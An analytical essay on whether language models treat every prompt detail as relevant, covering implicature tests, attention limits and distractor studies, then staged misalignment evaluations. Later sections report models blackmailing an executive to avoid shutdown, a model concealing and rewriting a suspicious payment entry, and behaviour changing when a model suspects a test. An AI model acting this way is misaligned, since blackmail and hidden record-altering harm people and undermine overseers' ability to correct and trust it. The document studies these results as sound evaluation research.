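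Grice never said exactly what makes a remark relevant, and Cognition and Culture's *Notes on relevance theory* points out that he stressed this vagueness. In *Relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) replaced Grice's maxims with one expectation, the presumption of optimal relevance. According to Literariness' *relevance theory* (2020), listeners may expect a remark to be relevant enough to be worth the effort of processing it, and as relevant as the speaker's abilities, goals and preferences allow.

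In *relevance theory*, relevance is broader than a fact's bearing on a task. Wilson and Sperber (2004) describe things as relevant to a person, and include thoughts and memories as well as remarks. If a dental hygienist asks how to boil an egg and mentions her move to Leeds, the remark may be worth hearing because it is friendly, even though it has nothing to do with boiling an egg.

The assumption could also come from pretraining. Writers usually have more time than speakers to remove what doesn't matter. Textbook authors choose the numbers in a problem, and novelists choose what to describe. Chekhov advised that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later. A base model trained to predict such text could learn that details mentioned early tend to matter later. Fine-tuning would then at most strengthen a tendency the model already had.

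Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, make a similar point about pretraining. If a text mentions a person or place, it will probably do so again, so a model predicts the next word better by drawing on what the text has already mentioned. They cite an early chatbot, BlenderBot, which was likely to say it had a dog if the user mentioned having one.

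A detail can come up again in a text without mattering to a question. Pretraining text also includes web pages full of menus and advertisements, so a model might learn to use every number only in prompts that look like textbook problems.

### Tests of implied meaning

A listener has to assume the reply about the supermarket is relevant to understand it, so tests of implied meaning give indirect evidence of when models acquire that assumption.

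In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested language models on 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and Juan replies, "I have to work". For most models, they checked whether the model gave "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86%. Without worked examples, base models scored 51% to 61%, while OpenAI's instruction-tuned models scored 71% to 82%.

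The cleanest comparison was between Cohere's 52-billion-parameter base model and its instruction-tuned version. Without worked examples, the base model scored 58.5% and the tuned model 60.2%. With five examples, the base model scored 65.1% and the tuned model 75.4%. The tuned model did just as well when the examples had random answers, so it probably learned the format from them rather than how to find the implied meaning.

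Newer base models do much better. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without worked examples. Three OLMo-2 base models scored 70.5% to 75.5%, about as well as most of OpenAI's tuned models in the earlier study. This supports the idea that models learn the assumption in pretraining. However, recent base models are often trained on exercises, and may have been trained on this test, whose exchanges have been public since 2020.

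Yu and colleagues also had models explain why a speaker might choose one reply over another with a similar meaning. For example, someone asked about going to the gym might say "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" instead of "yes". GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of 10. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got about 6, and models that had also been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO generally got 8 or more. Supervised fine-tuning alone didn't always help. GPT-4.1 rated the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 higher than its base version in 73.1% of comparisons, but rated the base version of the 32-billion-parameter model higher in 56.7%.

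Some of these gains could come from writing style, because GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and tuned models may write more like it. Still, both studies suggest that tuning often strengthens an ability that base models already have. Neither study included truly irrelevant replies, so a model that found meaning in every reply could have scored well. A model that understands people better might also recognise small talk better, and so use fewer stray details.

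### Attention gives every word some weight

An attention head first gives each earlier token a score s. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into the attention weights, which add up to one:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Attention weights are computed with exponentials, which are never zero, so every token gets some weight. If the relevant token has a score of 5 and ten others have a score of 0, the relevant token gets 94% of the weight. With a thousand others at 0, it gets 13%. If there are ten others at 0 and one irrelevant token that also scores 5, it gets 48%. Irrelevant text can therefore take weight from relevant tokens either by being long or by getting a high score.

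Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if attention scores stay within a fixed range, every token's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by d, no token among n can get more than exp(d)/n of the weight. When they gave a 4,000-token file to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, d averaged 5.69 across its attention heads. At that value, no token could get more than about 7% of the weight. But d reached 14.78 in some heads, which is high enough that the formula sets no practical limit for a text of that length.

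*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that attention "guarantees susceptibility to irrelevant or misleading context". This claim is too strong, because a small weight on irrelevant text doesn't have to change the answer.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested how well models find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of other statements about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

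Most of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with codes only for other things, accuracy stayed at 97% or more. The amount of attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the five models' losses, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Liu didn't alter the attention, so this correlation doesn't show that attention caused the errors. A second code for the river is also a contradiction rather than an unneeded detail. Without contradictions, the losses were small, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of their variation.

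### Interference without a hint

If attention alone can cause interference, text that nobody would take as a hint should sometimes make a model's answers worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this with blank spaces in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. In one problem, x1 was 100, x2 equalled x1 and x3 was x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model repeated all of this correctly and then replied that it didn't know x2.

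The effect varied between models. On GSM8K, 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.0 points but raised a Gemini model's by 6.2. Liu also found that spaces can lower accuracy more than words do. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without added text, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A presumption of relevance can't plausibly explain the drop to 36.0%, which may come from the strangeness of the input as much as from attention.

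A single unrelated word can also affect a model's answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a random word such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango. This made the models more likely to answer "Promotion", whether or not they were instruction-tuned. Added context could make such words 10 to 100 times as probable, but their initial probability was typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so most would have stayed unlikely.

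*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* measured the same effect for whole sentences. Adding a sentence to the prompt raised its probability as a reply by almost the same amount in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B (2.11 and 2.14 on a logarithmic scale), but it reduced accuracy much less in the tuned version. Tuning seems to have left the pull towards the added text in place but made it less likely to change the answer.

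Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved this pull and made five of six models more accurate on prompts with an added sentence. Specific heads therefore cause much of the harm, and what those heads do depends on training. Softmax prevents an attention weight from being exactly zero, but a model learns the scores that determine the weights, so it can learn to make a weight very small.

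*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) took networks trained to find the highest-priority item among at most 16 and made them attend only to the item with the highest score. This removed the problem of spreading attention too thinly, but the networks still chose correctly in only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Their scores contained small errors that had never mattered in the small sets used in training. Exercises without distractors could similarly leave a model with errors in how it scores unneeded facts, so the attention and training-task explanations may both be partly right.

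### Rewriting the prompt first

Weston and Sukhbaatar attributed models' distraction by irrelevant text to the attention mechanism. They proposed System 2 Attention, in which the model first rewrites the prompt without its irrelevant parts and then answers the rewritten version. On GSM-IC problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, the method raised Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

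They also tested 200 factual questions to which the user had added an opinion about the answer, such as a wrong guess. Rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored on the questions alone. When the model saw both the original prompt and the rewritten one, it scored only 74.5%, as one would expect if the original text itself interfered. However, a user's guess at the answer is a much stronger hint than a remark about two cats.

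Removing irrelevant text should help regardless of why the text was distracting, so the success of rewriting doesn't show that attention is the cause. The model also used ordinary attention to do the rewriting, so attention didn't prevent it from recognising much of the irrelevant text.

### When using the detail is correct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* repeats his example of a driver who says, "I'm low on gas", and is told there is a station around the corner. The driver can reasonably assume the station is open. A model that makes the same kind of assumption about a word problem may be interpreting the problem well, even if its answer doesn't match the answer key.

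Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, 44 German students received an uninformative description of a person together with useful statistics. They relied more on the description when they believed a psychologist had written it than when they believed a computer had drawn it at random. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that experiments often present irrelevant facts in a way that implies they matter, and so make people's judgement look worse than it is in ordinary life. The same objection applies to many of the irrelevant remarks in GSM-NoOp.

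Conversational norms may not fully explain this behaviour, even in people. In the dilution effect, irrelevant facts weaken the influence of useful ones on a judgement. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) reports that the effect disappeared when researchers gave participants reason to doubt that conversational norms applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found weak support at best for the conversational explanation. Later experiments with witness testimony, described in *The dilution effect*, minimised conversational cues and still produced the effect.

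Whether an assistant is right to use a detail also depends on how the detail got into the prompt. A user who types a fact into a question usually has a reason for including it. But memory software sometimes inserts a fact only because its wording resembles the question, and a search engine sometimes returns a useless page. In those cases, assuming that every detail matters is a mistake, although an understandable one if the model can't tell where the detail came from.

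Even when the user did supply a detail, the assistant has to work out why they included it. A friend who heard about the hygienist's cats and her move to Leeds might wish her luck, but wouldn't change the advice about the egg.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Tuned model compared with its base model | More distractors in the tuning data | Plausible and absurd distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
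| Training tasks | Uses unneeded details more | Uses them less | Plausible ones matter more |
| Pretraining text | About the same, or somewhat more | Uses them less, perhaps only in similar prompts | Plausible ones matter more |
| Attention | Some interference in both | Less interference, but some remains | Both can interfere |
| Correct inference | Uses hints better | May miss real hints | Only plausible ones matter |

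Comparisons of base and tuned models give the training-task explanation little support so far, because in several of them tuning made models less affected by distractors. That is consistent with the behaviour originating in pretraining or attention. But most of these tests measured accuracy, and none compared how often a tuned model and its base version mention an irrelevant personal detail.

Adding distractors to the training data made models better at ignoring them, but this doesn't show where the habit of treating every detail as important came from, since training could also correct a habit that began in pretraining. Results in which training made an existing model worse are more informative. In EffectWorld, Qwen3-4B became more likely to call unsuitable tools after training on examples without near misses. The training-task explanation directly predicts this result, but the result covers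 only tool use.

If using the details in a prompt is usually correct, training models on problems with irrelevant details might make them miss real hints. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test could mix problems that contain an irrelevant remark with problems in which a similar remark changes the answer.

Plausible distractors did more harm than absurd ones in GSM-IC and the 2026 re-run of GSM-NoOp. In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found that distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy and made the models' reasoning longer, but that the length of the distractors didn't have this effect on reasoning length. The models may have used the extra reasoning to check whether the similar text was useful. All four explanations are consistent with this pattern, because similar text can also get a higher attention score.

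Only attention readily explains why random words in a prompt do harm, and that kind of interference may matter less in larger models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* tested Qwen3 models of different sizes. From the smallest to the largest, the pull towards repeating an added opinion fell from 3.91 to 3.35, while the added opinion's influence on opinions that fitted the question rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Larger models seem to respond somewhat less to the exact words and more to what those words are about.

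The explanations are mostly compatible. Attention lets any text in the prompt affect the reply, pretraining could teach a model which text usually matters, and tuning could strengthen or weaken what it learned. Either kind of training could teach a model to infer correctly that a detail matters, so the source of the inference doesn't determine whether it is correct.

The experiment with the German students suggests a further way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could give a model the same word problem twice, once presented as a teacher's work and once with a note that a program had inserted a random sentence. If the model uses the extra sentence because it assumes the writer had a reason to include it, the note should remove most of the effect. If the sentence interferes through attention, or if the model has learned to use every number, the note should change little.

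Existing results are only suggestive. Telling code-davinci-002 that it could ignore irrelevant information improved its performance on GSM-IC only slightly, and Weston and Sukhbaatar found no consistent benefit from a similar instruction with Llama-2-70B-chat. Both models are old, and neither instruction said that the sentence added to the problem was random.

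## What the habit would mean for staged tests of misbehaviour

Researchers often test whether a model will misbehave by giving it a job, some tools and a set of documents in an invented situation, then recording what it does. Someone wrote every document for the test and chose its contents for a purpose. A model that assumes every detail matters might act on a fact that it would ignore in a real office's files. The test would then overstate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

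### The shutdown and the affair

The best-known example is a scenario that Anthropic, which makes Claude, published in June 2025. The model works as an e-mail assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company is abandoning. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

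The researchers had revised the prompts many times to make blackmail more likely, adding hints that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes the lead author, Aengus Lynch, as writing that "each detail mattered" in steering models towards harm.

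Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that putting many important facts next to each other in their prompts might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, which is another name for the presumption of relevance. The model may have been inclined to use all the information it had, including the e-mails about the affair, which it could have ignored.

Giving a model a compromising fact is not enough to make it use that fact as leverage. Control versions of the blackmail test kept the sensitive information about an affair but removed both the threat to the model and the conflict over goals, and no model resorted to blackmail. Another version kept the affair and the shutdown but removed the conflict. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65% to 1%, although Opus 4's fell only to 86%.

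These results rule out only a crude form of the presumption. With no shutdown to avoid and no goal to defend, Alex would gain nothing from blackmail, so a model could assume the affair matters and still find no use for it. The researchers also counted only cases of blackmail, not milder uses of the affair. In the version without a conflict, some models treated the affair as a reason to distrust Kyle, although his marriage had little to do with whether the replacement system worked better.

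If exercise-like prompts trigger the habit, as they may in schoolchildren, a model that recognises a test should use the affair for blackmail more often. But when the researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This is weak evidence against the idea that exercise-like prompts trigger the habit, because a model that suspects a test also has a reason to behave well.

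### An existence proof or a forecast

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". According to thezvi, Nostalgebraist mainly objected that Anthropic had not described a realistic threat, and that the scenario was too contrived to show what would have to happen in a real company for a model to do this kind of harm.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues more broadly criticised research on whether AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue their own goals. They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into what the animals did.

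Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Nostalgebraist that the scenario was an existence proof. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a single situation in which it blackmails someone without being told to shows that the training failed, however odd the situation is. Hubinger attributed the behaviour to the text predictor underneath the assistant, which comes close to accepting the Chekhov's gun explanation. The existence proof holds even if the model blackmails someone because the plot seems to call for it, but that explanation weakens any inference from the 96% figure to how often models would do this at work.

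The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk vivid. A policymaker who hears that a model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time may well take that figure as a forecast.

Nostalgebraist later rewrote the scenario to resemble real use more closely and was surprised that Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. This seemed to depend on an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, but Lynch reported that the behaviour persisted without that line. If the line did matter, part of the behaviour came from following a broad hint in the instructions rather than from making too much of a stray fact in an e-mail.

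### Adding filler

If packing important facts together encourages misbehaviour, surrounding them with dull material might reduce it. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this. They built 11 staged environments and independently varied 12 factors, including the amount of irrelevant filler. Across 628,653 runs of 23 models, they recorded *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions that the people in charge would disapprove of.

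They estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression:

log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂.

Here b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c depends on the setting of one factor. The effect of filler is the c for full filler minus the c for minimal filler. A difference of 0.69 doubles the odds, which would raise a rate of 5% to about 10%, or 50% to 67%.

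Anthropic's models showed more unsanctioned behaviour with more filler, while Meta's showed less. Filler made almost no difference to Google's models, and the results for OpenAI's were mixed. Only Meta's models showed the pattern expected from simple dilution.

The study tested dilution, not the assumption itself. The important facts stayed in the prompt however much filler was added, so a model that assumes every message matters could read eight more dull ones and still act on the important one. The study didn't measure whether models treated the dull messages as significant too, which would reveal the assumption. The dilution was also mild. In one environment, full filler meant 16 e-mails instead of 8, whereas a real inbox may hold thousands.

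The type of misbehaviour also makes the results harder to interpret. In seven of the ten environments that varied the filler, the unsanctioned act was to withhold or dismiss something, for example by marking a genuine security alert as spam. A model that presumes every detail is relevant should do this less often. An average over all the environments therefore mixes cases where the presumption would encourage misbehaviour with cases where it would discourage it.

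Some of the filler may also have been informative. In one environment, adding filler raised the number of false security alerts from two to six. If a batch contains one genuine alert, its share of the alerts falls from a third to a seventh, so a model has more reason to suspect that any given alert is false.

Another result in the study gives the Chekhov's gun idea some support. Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose had little effect on models' behaviour, while a conflict between the model's goals and the company's had one of the largest effects. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that prominent parts of the story influence models more than the consequences of their actions do. But the conflict often took up several paragraphs, while the chance of success was mentioned more subtly, so models may have overlooked it. For recent Claude models, much of the effect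 of conflict came from one environment, in which they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an e-mail as instructed.

### Noticing the affair and leaving it alone

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. A fuller report with the same title, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes the training changes that led to this result.

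The researchers concluded that the earlier safety training had left a gap because nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. When a model then had to act alone in an office scenario, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories, a pattern it had learned in pretraining. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour. On this account, the behaviour comes mainly from pretraining, but the account concerns how an AI character acts and not specifically whether the model assumes that every detail matters.

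Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only slightly, from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text.

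Kutasov and colleagues publish a sample of a model's reasoning after training on that advice. The model first considers blackmailing Kyle with the affair, and notes that the evidence could destroy his marriage. It then rejects this as manipulative and accepts the shutdown. The model still treated the affair as something it could use, so the training had changed what it did with the detail without stopping it from noticing it. This is only one sample, but it shows that a model can assume a detail is relevant without misbehaving.

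One of the experiments resembles training with distractors. The researchers added descriptions of tools to conversations that never needed them, and made the developer's instructions more varied. Models trained partly on these conversations improved faster on the staged tests. The researchers attribute this to greater variety. Practice at ignoring unneeded tools could also have contributed, but the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show whether it did.

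The perfect scores need some qualification. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not later models, on scenarios similar to the tests. In its report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld full results for the blackmail scenario and two others because the model often said that it was being tested. For models trained after June 2025, the training data may also have included accounts of the blackmail scenario.

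The improvement isn't universal. In a replication, *From 8B to Frontier* found blackmail rates of 0% to 1% in recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed, yet it leaked secrets in 49% of runs of another scenario, so a low blackmail rate doesn't show that a model won't misuse sensitive information in other situations.

The same model can treat the same detail very differently from one run to the next. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scenario in which GPT-5.5 helped a fictional founder close a company whose files listed a $35,000 payment to the founder's own account. In one run, the model read that entry, left it out of a reply to a worried investor and later rewrote the entry at the founder's request. In another, it found further evidence about the payment and,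 against the founder's wishes, warned the investors.

### A design that would isolate the presumption

Researchers could isolate the presumption of relevance by adapting the proposed word-problem test in which a note says that a program inserted a sentence at random. Suppose the company announces the shutdown separately and then gives the model twelve of Kyle's e-mails, one of which reveals the affair. In half of the runs, a note says that a colleague chose these twelve for the task. In the other half, a note of the same length says that a program drew them at random from 40,000. The affair is equally prominent and useful as leverage in both cases, so a model that presumes relevance should use it as leverage less often with the second note.

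The second note might also make a model more cautious in general, or change whether it suspects a test. To check this, the researchers could build a companion scenario in which the harmful act needs nothing from the twelve e-mails, such as deleting the shutdown order. If L is the log odds of the harmful act, the effect of the presumption is

(L with chosen e-mails − L with random e-mails) for blackmail − the same difference for deletion.

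Suppose the blackmail rate is 40% with the first note and 25% with the second, which halves the odds. If the deletion rate is 20% with either note, the presumption probably caused the drop in blackmail. If deletion falls from 20% to 11%, its odds also halve, and the second note has probably just made the model more cautious. Detecting an effect of this size with 80% probability would take about 360 runs of each of the four versions. A convincing study would also need several different stories, since any one story may have peculiarities.

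The researchers should measure more than blackmail, because many current models would score zero with either note. They should also record whether the model's reasoning mentions the affair and whether any action, harmful or not, draws on it. The e-mails could include some striking but useless facts, such as that Kyle keeps bees. A model that assumes every detail is relevant should find uses for these facts too. NoisyBench's alignment tasks added only distracting text, but here the researchers could compare useless facts with a tempting one in the same prompt.

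How researchers develop the scenario can also affect the result. If they adjust it until blackmail appears and then remove one element, they will tend to see less blackmail whichever element they remove, because the original rate was partly due to luck. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of factors. In the two-note design, researchers would use both notes equally often while developing the scenario, and stop changing it before they started counting results.

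*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) shows that adding a single sentence about an alignment test lowered the average willingness of 20 models to start a war by 13.43 points on a 100-point scale. The sentence also changed which information in the scenario influenced their judgements. A note about how the e-mails were chosen could similarly change how much weight a model gives the affair, even if its overall rate of misbehaviour stays the same.

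To test whether training tasks are responsible, the researchers could run the experiment on two copies of a model whose fine-tuning data differed only in the share of prompts with distractors. If they are, the note should make less difference to the copy trained with more distractors, because it would be less likely to assume that all the chosen e-mails mattered.
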